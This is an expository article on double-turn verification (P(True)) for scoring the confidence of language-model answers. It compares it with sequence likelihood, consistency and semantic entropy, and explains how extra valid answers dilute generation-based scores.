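# Double-turn verification as a confidence method for language models

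## What a confidence score measures and where it can come from

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Double-turn verification gets this score by querying a language model twice. The model first answers a question, such as "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol?", with an answer such as "Acetaminophen". It is then shown the question and its answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is the confidence score.

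Software needs a confidence score because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. A pharmacy's chat assistant could give the answer "Acetaminophen" when the score is high, and decline to answer or check a drug label when it is low. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists similar options: leave the question unanswered, warn the user, or supplement the model with a search. Other systems use the score to decide which model should answer the question, or how much computation to spend on it.

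There are several ways to get a confidence score without a second query, and most of them start from the probabilities a model computes while it writes.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

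Temperature is a setting that divides the logits before this conversion. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the two tokens' logits, which raises the probability of 0.88 to 0.98. At 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so asking the same question again should produce the same answer. Methods that compare several answers to one question therefore need a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues sampled the answers they compared at temperature 1 and generated the answer they graded in a separate run at 0.1.

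### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be good in two different ways, and a method may manage one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that get 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

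$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The best possible value is zero.

Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, is whether correct answers tend to score above wrong ones. Only the order of the scores matters. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100, so they report 0.75 as 75.

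Take four answers. The two correct ones score 0.9 and 0.6, the two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one:

| Correct answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Correct answer ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |

The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs of correct and wrong answers, so AUROC is 0.75. For ECE, each of the four answers falls into its own bin, and the gaps of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 average 0.35. Four answers are far too few for a reliable ECE, but the arithmetic is the same with four thousand. Halving every score preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75, but average confidence drops from 0.60 to 0.30 while accuracy remains 0.50.

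The opposite case is a model that gives every answer the same confidence score. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) imagine such a model reporting 90% confidence while its accuracy rises from 0.28 to 0.9. ECE falls from 0.62 to 0, but AUROC stays the same because a constant score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. They saw something close to this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.80 while the stated confidence hardly changed, so ECE improved a great deal, but AUROC got worse.

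Which confidence method ranks higher can depend on the measure. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, ran a small Llama model on GSM8K and scored confidence in its answers in two ways: by the probability of the generated text, and by a hybrid that also used agreement among repeated answers. The hybrid had the lower ECE (0.081 against 0.104), but the probability alone had the better AUROC (0.838 against 0.786).

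Whether calibration or ordering matters depends on the decision. A service that promises to show only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right needs calibrated scores, while one that looks up the most doubtful tenth of its answers needs only a good ordering. Another reason AUROC dominates this literature is that many scores are not probabilities of being correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for this reason. A model's self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

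### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence score clears a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold varies gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises performance across all thresholds, and lower values are better.

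*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the common form as a plain average of selective risks over evenly spaced coverage levels. For the four answers above, keeping only the top-scoring one (0.9, correct) gives an error rate of 0. Keeping two gives 1/2, because the answer at 0.7 is wrong. Keeping three gives 1/3, and keeping all four gives 1/2, so the average is 1/3. A perfect ordering of the same answers would have given about 0.21, and the worst ordering about 0.79.

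So even perfect ranking does not bring AURC to zero if the model makes mistakes, and a more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its confidence scores are no better. AURC is also calculated differently across papers, so comparing figures between them is risky, though comparisons within a paper are safe. For example, Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, joins the points with straight lines and adds a starting point at zero coverage with an error rate of 1, which would turn the 1/3 above into roughly 0.40. Farquhar and colleagues use the area under the rejection accuracy curve, which averages accuracy instead of error, so a higher value is better.

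### Five scores for one answer

**Sequence likelihood** is the probability the model gave to its whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If "Acetaminophen" takes four tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, the sequence likelihood is 0.66. If the model instead wrote a full sentence of eight such tokens, it would be 0.43, although the claim about Tylenol is the same. A common correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers the same score, equivalent to 0.9 per token. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but acknowledge that it has little theory behind it, despite some empirical success. Sequence likelihood takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the token probabilities. But some commercial services do not reveal them, and the score mixes doubt about the fact with doubt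 about the phrasing.

To measure **consistency**, one asks the model the same question repeatedly and counts how often its answers agree. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the MACE benchmark, illustrates this with a version of the Tylenol question. Of 20 sampled answers, 18 are acetaminophen, so the score is 0.9. Wang and colleagues' formula measures agreement with the majority answer, whereas Xiong and colleagues' measures agreement with one original answer. The two scores are the same when the original answer is the majority answer. If it is one of the other two answers, Xiong and colleagues' formula gives it at most 0.1. Both formulas require deciding when two answers count as the same, and Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to do this. Consistency can fail to detect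 a widely held misconception, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer 20 times scores 1.

**Semantic entropy** measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* because ordinary entropy treats different phrasings of the same answer as different answers. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy, which sums $-p \ln p$ over the three strings, is 0.94. Semantic entropy first groups answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster with probability 0.9. "London" stays in its own cluster at 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

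If the two stray answers in the Tylenol samples agree with each other, the clusters hold 0.9 and 0.1 of the samples and the entropy is again 0.33. This version only counts samples, so it works without token probabilities. High entropy means low confidence, and Wang and colleagues convert entropy $H$ into confidence with $e^{-H}$, so 0.33 becomes about 0.72. This confidence applies to the question as a whole, whereas consistency and sequence likelihood apply to a particular answer.

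**A number stated with the answer** is the most direct method. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level from 0 to 100, and the model writes, for example, "Acetaminophen, 95%". This method requires access only to the model's text, but the stated confidence is often too high. On GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues found that the numbers were mostly between 80 and 100, usually at multiples of five, while accuracy was well below that. Their models date from 2023 and earlier, but the small Llama model that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested in 2025 was also overconfident on GSM8K. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65.1% and its AUROC was 0.548, barely above guessing. In one variant of the method, the model lists several candidate answers with a number for each.

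**A second query about the answer** is sent after the model has answered. It repeats the question with the answer, "Acetaminophen", and asks whether that answer is correct. The score may be P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True", or a percentage that the model writes if the query asks for one.

There is some evidence that it helps to ask for a model's confidence after it has answered. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models reported before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791. The gains varied across subjects and were modest for factual recall, which includes the Tylenol question. This comparison does not show that a second query beats the token probabilities or the agreement among samples already available from the answering step.

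### Single-turn and double-turn methods

Wang and colleagues sort 15 confidence methods by where in the conversation the score comes from. Nine are single-turn methods, which take confidence from the answering step. These include sequence likelihood, consistency, semantic entropy and a confidence number stated with the answer. The other six, of which P(True) is the best known, are double-turn methods, which pose a second query after the answer is given.

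A turn is one prompt and the reply to it, so "single-turn" and "double-turn" describe the number of turns, not the amount of computation. Consistency is single-turn even though it may need 20 answers, because each answer replies to the same prompt without taking the others into account. Wang and colleagues used 20 samples per question for consistency and semantic entropy, but only one for the stated number. A bare True/False check needs the original answer and one further run of the model, so a double-turn method can easily take less computation than a single-turn one.

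Verification can also take more compute, because some verification queries include a list of other sampled answers beside the one being judged, and the model has to generate those samples first. The version of P(True) that Farquhar and colleagues tested drew the same set of samples as semantic entropy and then ran the verification query as well.

Confidence methods differ in the event whose probability the score reflects. Sequence likelihood and consistency depend on how likely the model is to produce a particular answer, which is a problem when a question has several right answers that compete for the same probability. A verification query gives the model one answer and asks it to judge that answer.

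## How a True/False query is turned into a confidence score

Computing P(True) takes four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A program copies the question and the answer into a new prompt, the verification query, which asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The model reads this prompt and computes a logit for every token that could come next.
4. The program converts the logits for "True" and "False" into a number between 0 and 1.

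The number measures how likely the model is to write "True" at that point. It is a good estimate of correctness only if the model's True/False judgments are accurate, which has to be tested.

Wang and colleagues have the model write its answer at temperature 0. Phalod uses multiple-choice questions and takes the option whose tokens have the highest average log-probability as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write anything. The verification query needs only the text of the answer, so the remaining steps are the same for both methods.

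### The wording of the query

The verification query in the MACE study has a system prompt, which sets the model's role, and a user prompt with three parts. Filled in for the Tylenol question, it looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Calls the model a "rigorous fact-checking assistant", asks it to judge whether the answer is factually correct, and forbids explanations |
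| Instruction | Tells the model to reply True if the answer is correct and False if it is not |
| Input | The question ("What is the active ingredient in Tylenol?") and the model's answer ("Acetaminophen") |
| Output format | True / False |

The query includes no solved examples and no "unsure" option. It does not ask whether acetaminophen is the only correct answer or the best one.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter query to test ten open-weight models in six languages. The English query gives the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, allows only "True" or "False" as a reply, and ends with "Answer:".

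How the query ends matters because the program looks only at the next token. Many models have one token for "True" and another for "True" with a space in front, and the last character of the prompt affects which is more likely. Phalod ends the query with a space after "Answer:" to make the next token more predictable.

The method also fails if the model starts its reply with something other than a verdict. Some recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the first token would belong to the reasoning. Yeom and colleagues tested one such model, Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off. Even without a reasoning block, the most likely first token sometimes disagrees with the answer the model goes on to write. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this known problem and limit their claims to first-token scores.

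### Four ways to read the verdict

The simplest confidence score is the softmax probability of the token "True", which Wang and colleagues use in their P(True)-Prob method. This score excludes any probability the model assigns to other spellings, such as lowercase "true", even though they express the same verdict.

Phalod avoids this by adding up the spellings. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of tokens that spell "True" in some form, including upper-case forms and forms with a leading space, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the same for "False". If $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the score is

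$$\ell_{\text{True}} = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} e^{\ell_v}, \qquad \ell_{\text{False}} = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} e^{\ell_v}, \qquad P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula is equivalent to dividing the total probability of the "True" spellings by the total probability of the "True" and "False" spellings together. If a model has no single token for either word, Phalod's program uses the tokens "1" and "0" instead.

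Yeom and colleagues take only the largest logit on each side:

$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma\left(\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \ell_t - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \ell_f\right)$$

Their sets contain "True" and "true", or "False" and "false", each with and without a leading space.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "True", 1.0 for "true", 1.5 for "False" and 0 for "false", and no other token has any probability. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 15.59.

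| Reading | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "True" token alone | 7.39 / 15.59 | 0.47 |
| Sum of the spellings | (7.39 + 2.72) / 15.59 | 0.65 |
| Largest logit on each side | σ(2.0 − 1.5) | 0.62 |

A system that accepts answers scoring above 0.5 would reject this answer on the first reading and accept it on the other two, although the model's output is the same in all three cases.

The gap widens if the model assigns probability to unrelated tokens. If the token "The" has a logit of 2.0, as it might when the model could begin a full sentence, the total rises to 22.98 and the score from the "True" token alone falls to 0.32. The other two scores stay at 0.65 and 0.62 because both compare only the "True" side with the "False" side. A low score from the "True" token alone can therefore mean either that the model has low confidence in the answer or that it was likely to reply in the wrong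 format.

Summing over each answer's spellings gives nearly the same score as taking only the largest logit when one spelling of True and one of False have nearly all the probability. The scores differ most when one answer's probability is spread evenly over several spellings and the other's is concentrated in one. With four spellings per answer, the choice of method could move a score of 0.5 as high as 0.8.

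The fourth reading is for services that don't return token probabilities. The program sends the verification query repeatedly at a temperature above zero and calculates the share of replies that are "True". Wang and colleagues call this P(True)-Consis. In the example above, without the extra token, about 13 of 20 replies would be "True" or "true", for a score of 0.65.

The share of "True" verdicts among the samples is a noisy estimate. If the true value is 0.65, the standard error with 20 samples is about 0.11, so the score could easily be 0.55 or 0.75. The estimate is also coarse, which matters most at the top of the scale. In Yeom and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B's median P(True) on one set of factual questions was 1.000 to three decimal places, although only 50.2% of its answers were correct. The logits still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.862. Sampling would lose much of that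 order, because answers at 0.99 and 0.9995 would both usually get 20 "True" verdicts out of 20.

The temperature also matters, because at temperature 0 the share of True verdicts could only be 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues list self-verification among the methods they ran at temperature 0, yet they describe P(True)-Consis as a frequency over several sampling runs. They do not make clear what temperature or how many verdicts P(True)-Consis used, so its results are harder to interpret than those of P(True)-Prob.

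Reading the first token is harder outside English. Yeom and colleagues found that the English words "true" and "false" are single tokens in all ten of their models. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one word of the pair takes several tokens in most of the models, so the first token would cover only the beginning of the word. In French, that beginning was a single letter in nine of the ten models. Yeom and colleagues therefore translated the query but kept "True" and "False" in English as the permitted replies.

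### Adding a candidate list or asking for a number

Wang and colleagues also test a query that includes a list of candidate answers. For example, the query might list "acetaminophen, ibuprofen, aspirin" below the model's answer, "Acetaminophen". The model still judges only its own answer. The list supplies alternatives that the model might not otherwise have considered, and if repeated answers stay in the list, it also shows how often the model gave each one. A score from such a query is no longer independent of the answering step, because the candidates are sampled in that step.

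When a question has several correct answers, some of the candidates may be correct as well as the answer being judged. A model might take these candidates as evidence that the answer is wrong, or it might recognise that they can all be right. The query does not specify whether more than one answer can be correct, and the MACE experiment measures the effect on the scores.

The other variant is Self-Ask, which Wang and colleagues credit to Tian and colleagues (2023). Its prompt asks the model to write its confidence that its answer is correct as a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, and gives 0.85 as an example. This number is the score, so Self-Ask works with any service that returns text and needs only one reply.

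A Self-Ask score comes from a separate query, unlike a number stated with the answer. The model writes the score as text, such as "0.85", whereas P(True) is calculated from the model's probabilities for a one-word verdict. The model may have given "0.90" almost the same probability as "0.85", and the score would not show it.

These choices make up the six double-turn methods in the MACE study. P(True)-Prob, P(True)-Consis and Self-Ask each come with and without a candidate list.

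### The origin of P(True)

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They studied four language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Nearly all their experiments used pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained further to act as chat assistants.

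The researchers first tested models on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tasks. When the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model had to reply with a letter, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. But a model can be well calibrated on these questions by comparing the options with each other, without knowing whether any of them is correct.

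Kadavath and colleagues tested for that knowledge by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing the new option.

Asking about one answer at a time worked better. The prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, offered "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended with "The proposed answer is:". The original P(True) was therefore the probability of option (A), not of the word "True", which avoids the problem of different spellings. The first test used existing multiple-choice questions, pairing each once with the correct option and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

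They then had the models judge their own answers, sampled at temperature 1, on five kinds of task:

- trivia questions (TriviaQA)
- filling in a missing word in a passage (Lambada)
- arithmetic
- GSM8K math problems, with written solutions
- short Python programs (HumanEval)

A model's own answers may be harder for it to judge than options written by people. A random wrong option is often easy to dismiss, but a wrong answer the model wrote is one it found plausible. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote a piece of text. It would get the same True/False prompt if a person had written the answer.

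Calibration depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. With a fixed prompt of six hand-written examples, the largest model's scores clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones but were poorly calibrated. They were typically near 0.5, and on arithmetic almost all answers scored above 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition zero-shot because the examples do not come from the task being tested. Their 20-shot condition used 20 examples from the task itself. Adding more examples of this kind improved calibration more than AUROC.

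Most later work leaves the examples out of the query. The MACE study's query has none, so the good calibration Kadavath and colleagues got with 20 examples is only weak evidence that the MACE scores are well calibrated.

Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. For example, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the gap grew as models got larger. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to verify answers improves faster than the ability to generate them. A further experiment, in which models of one size judged answers from models of another, was consistent with this. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge.

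The trend is less clear in their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between P(True) and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a constant P(True) of 0.5 gives 0.25. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, the score did not improve steadily with size, because small models got nearly everything wrong. A model that is wrong 95% of the time would score 0.05 if it gave every answer a P(True) of 0.

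This paper also introduced the candidate list. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, presented them to the model as "brainstormed ideas" and asked about one of them. In their example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The repeated name is a hint, much like the agreement a consistency score measures, but the model itself has to weigh it.

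Showing the model comparison samples significantly improved performance on the short-answer tasks but helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are long. Combining the samples with 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task. The fixed six-example prompt was the first one tried and was not optimised, so these results may understate what a better prompt could do. One of its examples asks for the name of a celebrated civil rights leader, a question with many correct answers. The list of samples contains several different names, and the model is supposed to judge "Martin Luther King" true.

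Most people now use chat assistants rather than pretrained models, and these assistants usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. In a brief test of models trained this way, Kadavath and colleagues found very poor calibration, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three sets of questions. If two options have logits that differ by 4, this would lower the probability of the likelier one from 0.98 to 0.83. With two options, the correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve AUROC. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

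### P(True) and P(IK)

The same paper introduced another score, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. It predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, without referring to any particular answer. For the Tylenol question, P(IK) can be computed before the model writes "Acetaminophen", whereas P(True) cannot.

P(IK) also needs training. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model, and to train it they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The model thus learned to predict the share of its answers that would be correct.

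P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used in training and less well on other kinds. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on Lambada. Adding Lambada, arithmetic and Python problems to the training data raised the Lambada figure to 0.853. On GSM8K, which was in neither training set, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752.

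P(IK) changes with the information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

A question with many correct answers shows how the two scores differ. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A composite integer is a product of two smaller positive integers. About three quarters of the integers in this range are composite, so a model that picks at random has a P(IK) target of about 0.75, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. If it picks 51, the verification query is whether 51 is a correct answer. To judge that reliably, the model has to know what the word means and notice that 51 is 3 times 17.

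Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model knew the answer to a question from the entropy, or spread, of 200 sampled answers. On HumanEval, these predictions became less accurate as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote several different working programs for the same problem, which raised the entropy even though the programs were correct.

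## Why extra valid answers dilute generation scores but need not lower verification scores

The HumanEval result is one case of a general problem. When a model can generate several correct answers to a question, it divides its probability among them. Each answer then gets a lower score than it would if it were the only correct one, even though the model is no more likely to be wrong. Extra correct answers need not lower a verification score, because the model doesn't have to divide its probability among them when it verifies one.

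### Probability splitting

Let $g(a)$ be the probability that a model replies to a question with answer $a$, counting every wording of that answer together. The model gives one answer at a time, so these probabilities sum to 1 over all possible answers, right and wrong:

$$\sum_a g(a) = 1$$

Let $A$ be the share of this probability that belongs to correct answers, which is also the model's accuracy on the question when it samples at temperature 1. If there are $k$ correct answers and the model is equally likely to give any of them, each has

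$$g(a) = \frac{A}{k}$$

Suppose that $A$ is 0.9 and that a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.1:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Generation probability of each correct answer | Semantic entropy $H$ | Confidence, $e^{-H}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

A system that accepts answers with a generation probability above 0.5 would accept the correct answer when there is only one but reject every correct answer when there are two or more. Consistency has the same problem because it estimates $g(a)$ by counting samples.

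Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, derive the uncertainty of a model that is always right. Each of $N$ valid answers has probability $1/N$, so the uncertainty, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is $\log N$. For a model that is sometimes wrong, the uncertainty is $\log k - \log A$, where $k$ is the number of correct answers and $A$ is the model's accuracy. The score combines both terms, so a probability of 0.15 could come from a model that is 90% accurate on a question with six correct answers, or from one that is 15% accurate on a question with one.

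The model's most likely answer scores lowest when probability is split evenly among the correct answers. If six correct answers share a total probability of 0.9 but one of them has 0.8, that answer scores only 0.1 below the total. The amount of dilution therefore depends on how many of the correct answers the model can produce and how evenly it spreads probability among them. Consistent with the derivation, a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Goloburda and colleagues, found that the probability of the most likely answer falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total for all valid answers stays stable.

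### Verification probabilities have no fixed total

Let $v(a)$ be the P(True) of answer $a$. "True" and "False" share the probability within one query, but the model scores each answer in a separate query, so the scores of different answers need not sum to 1. Six answers could each have $v(a) = 0.9$, for a total of 5.4.

There is still a rule for what the total should be. Let $K$ be the number of correct answers, which the model may not know. If $v(a)$ is the model's probability that $a$ is correct, and its beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, then

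$$\sum_a v(a) = \mathbb{E}[K]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[K]$ is the number of correct answers the model expects. Each answer adds 1 to $K$ if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so on average it adds $v(a)$.

If a coherent model is sure that a question has exactly one correct answer, its verification scores for all possible answers add up to 1, as its generation scores do. If it gives "Canberra" 0.7 as the capital of Australia, it has only 0.3 left for all other cities. If the model knows that a question has six correct answers, its verification scores add up to 6, so each correct answer can score close to 1.

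Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They sampled four answers to each question, mainly from Google's PaLM 2 model, and compared two kinds of follow-up query. In one, they listed the answers as lettered options and scored each answer by the probability of its letter. In the other, they showed the model a single answer and asked whether it was correct. The letters' probabilities sum to 1, so two correct options must split the probability between them, which Ren and colleagues call probability dispersion. A second query therefore prevents this splitting only if the model judges each answer separately.

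On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the yes-or-no score had an AUROC of 0.738 with PaLM 2, against 0.532 for the score based on letters. The researchers then added "None of the above" to the list and treated a low probability for that option as high confidence. This new score had an AUROC of 0.726, which nearly closed the gap. The change let the model reject every listed answer, and it also removed the splitting, because the new score depends on the combined probability of all the listed answers. Because the change did both, the experiment cannot show how much of the original gap came from splitting.

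### The headache-drug example

Wang and colleagues pair the Tylenol question with another: "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" Both get 18 correct answers in 20 samples. The correct Tylenol answers all agree, which gave the consistency of 0.9, but the correct headache answers split into 6 for acetaminophen and 12 for ibuprofen:

| Answer | Samples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
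| Acetaminophen | 6 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Ibuprofen | 12 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answers | 2 of 20 | at most 0.1 |

The paper reports a confidence of 0.3, the share for acetaminophen, but its majority-answer formula would give 0.6. Both figures are well below 0.9, even though the model is as accurate on this question as on the Tylenol question. If the two wrong answers agree, semantic entropy is 0.90, which gives a confidence of 0.41, compared with 0.72 for the Tylenol question.

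The score of 0.3 is ambiguous. If the model had answered the Tylenol question with "acetaminophen" 6 times and with various wrong drugs 14 times, acetaminophen would also score 0.3, and in that case the score would match the model's accuracy.

A verification query avoids the ambiguity if the model can evaluate each drug separately. If it classifies both as headache remedies, it might give each a P(True) of 0.95. This number is illustrative because the paper's example has no verification scores.

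Adding 0.3 and 0.6 to get back to 0.9 would repair consistency, but only if we already knew that both drugs were correct, which is what the confidence score was supposed to estimate. The shares of all the sampled answers, right and wrong, always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues included this sum as a baseline, and its AUROC was 0.50, as it must be for any constant score.

### How the split enters sequence likelihood

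Other valid answers can lower an answer's sequence likelihood, even though the likelihood is calculated from that answer alone. Acetaminophen and ibuprofen share the probability at the point where they differ, which is usually the first token. If the first token of "Acetaminophen" has a probability of 0.3 and its other three tokens are nearly certain, the sequence likelihood is about 0.3.

Correcting for length hides some of this drop. In a four-token answer, a likelihood of 0.3 becomes 0.74 per token, and a likelihood of 0.9 becomes 0.97. In an eight-token answer, 0.3 becomes 0.86. The valid answers split the probability at only one token, so the effect of the split shrinks as the answer gets longer.

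Wang and colleagues looked for the split in Llama 3.1 70B by measuring the entropy of its 20 most likely first tokens:

| Correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.68 |

For example, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model asked to name one winner can correctly start with "Martin" or "Frederick".

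An entropy of 1.22 is equivalent to an even choice among 3.4 tokens, and 1.68 to an even choice among 5.4. The increase of 0.46 is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the maximum of $\ln 6$, or 1.79. Entropy would rise by that much if a model were always right and went from one answer to an even choice among six with different first tokens. Llama may know only some of the answers, prefer one of them, or put much of its probability on wrong answers. Some correct answers may also start with the same token.

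### Surface form competition

Different wordings of one answer also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studied this in multiple-choice tests where the model's answer is the option with the highest generation probability. One question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list. This can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than a wrong option.

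*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all wordings of an option minus the probability of the listed wording. Suppose a model asked for the most populous nation in North America gives "USA" a probability of 0.5, "United States" 0.3 and "U.S. of A." 0.01. If only "U.S. of A." is on the list, the loss is 0.8, and "Canada" scores higher with any probability above 0.01.

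Merging answers by meaning fixes this. The three names for the United States then count as one answer with a probability of 0.81. Semantic entropy merges sampled answers in the same way, but it correctly keeps acetaminophen and ibuprofen in separate clusters because they are different drugs. The derivation above already counts all wordings of an answer together, so probability is still split among different valid answers even when the merging is perfect.

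Holtzman and colleagues propose another fix. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". This raises the score of rare wordings like "whirlpool bath". But the probability after the generic phrase doesn't depend on how many correct answers the question has, so the division doesn't remove the factor of $1/k$.

### When verification scores can still fall

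The argument does not guarantee that P(True) is independent of the number of valid answers. Wang and colleagues say their double-turn scores fall less because verifying an answer does not require choosing among alternatives. Whether verification avoids that choice depends on the query and on how the model judges the answer.

The query may imply that only one answer can be right. Kadavath and colleagues define P(True) as the probability that a sample is "the correct answer", although their prompt only asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. If a model takes the query to mean that exactly one answer counts and considers six equally good, a coherent P(True) for each is at most 1/6. Later experiments change the query to ask whether an answer is uniquely determined.

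Including a list of candidate answers in the verification query can also make valid answers compete again, because a model that sees 12 samples of ibuprofen and 6 of acetaminophen may give acetaminophen a lower score. In the study by Ren and colleagues, adding the other sampled answers to the yes-or-no query lowered PaLM 2's AUROC from 0.738 to 0.688. GPT-3's AUROC rose from 0.485 to 0.514, but both values are close to chance. AUROC measures ranking, so these results do not show whether the scores of correct answers fell.

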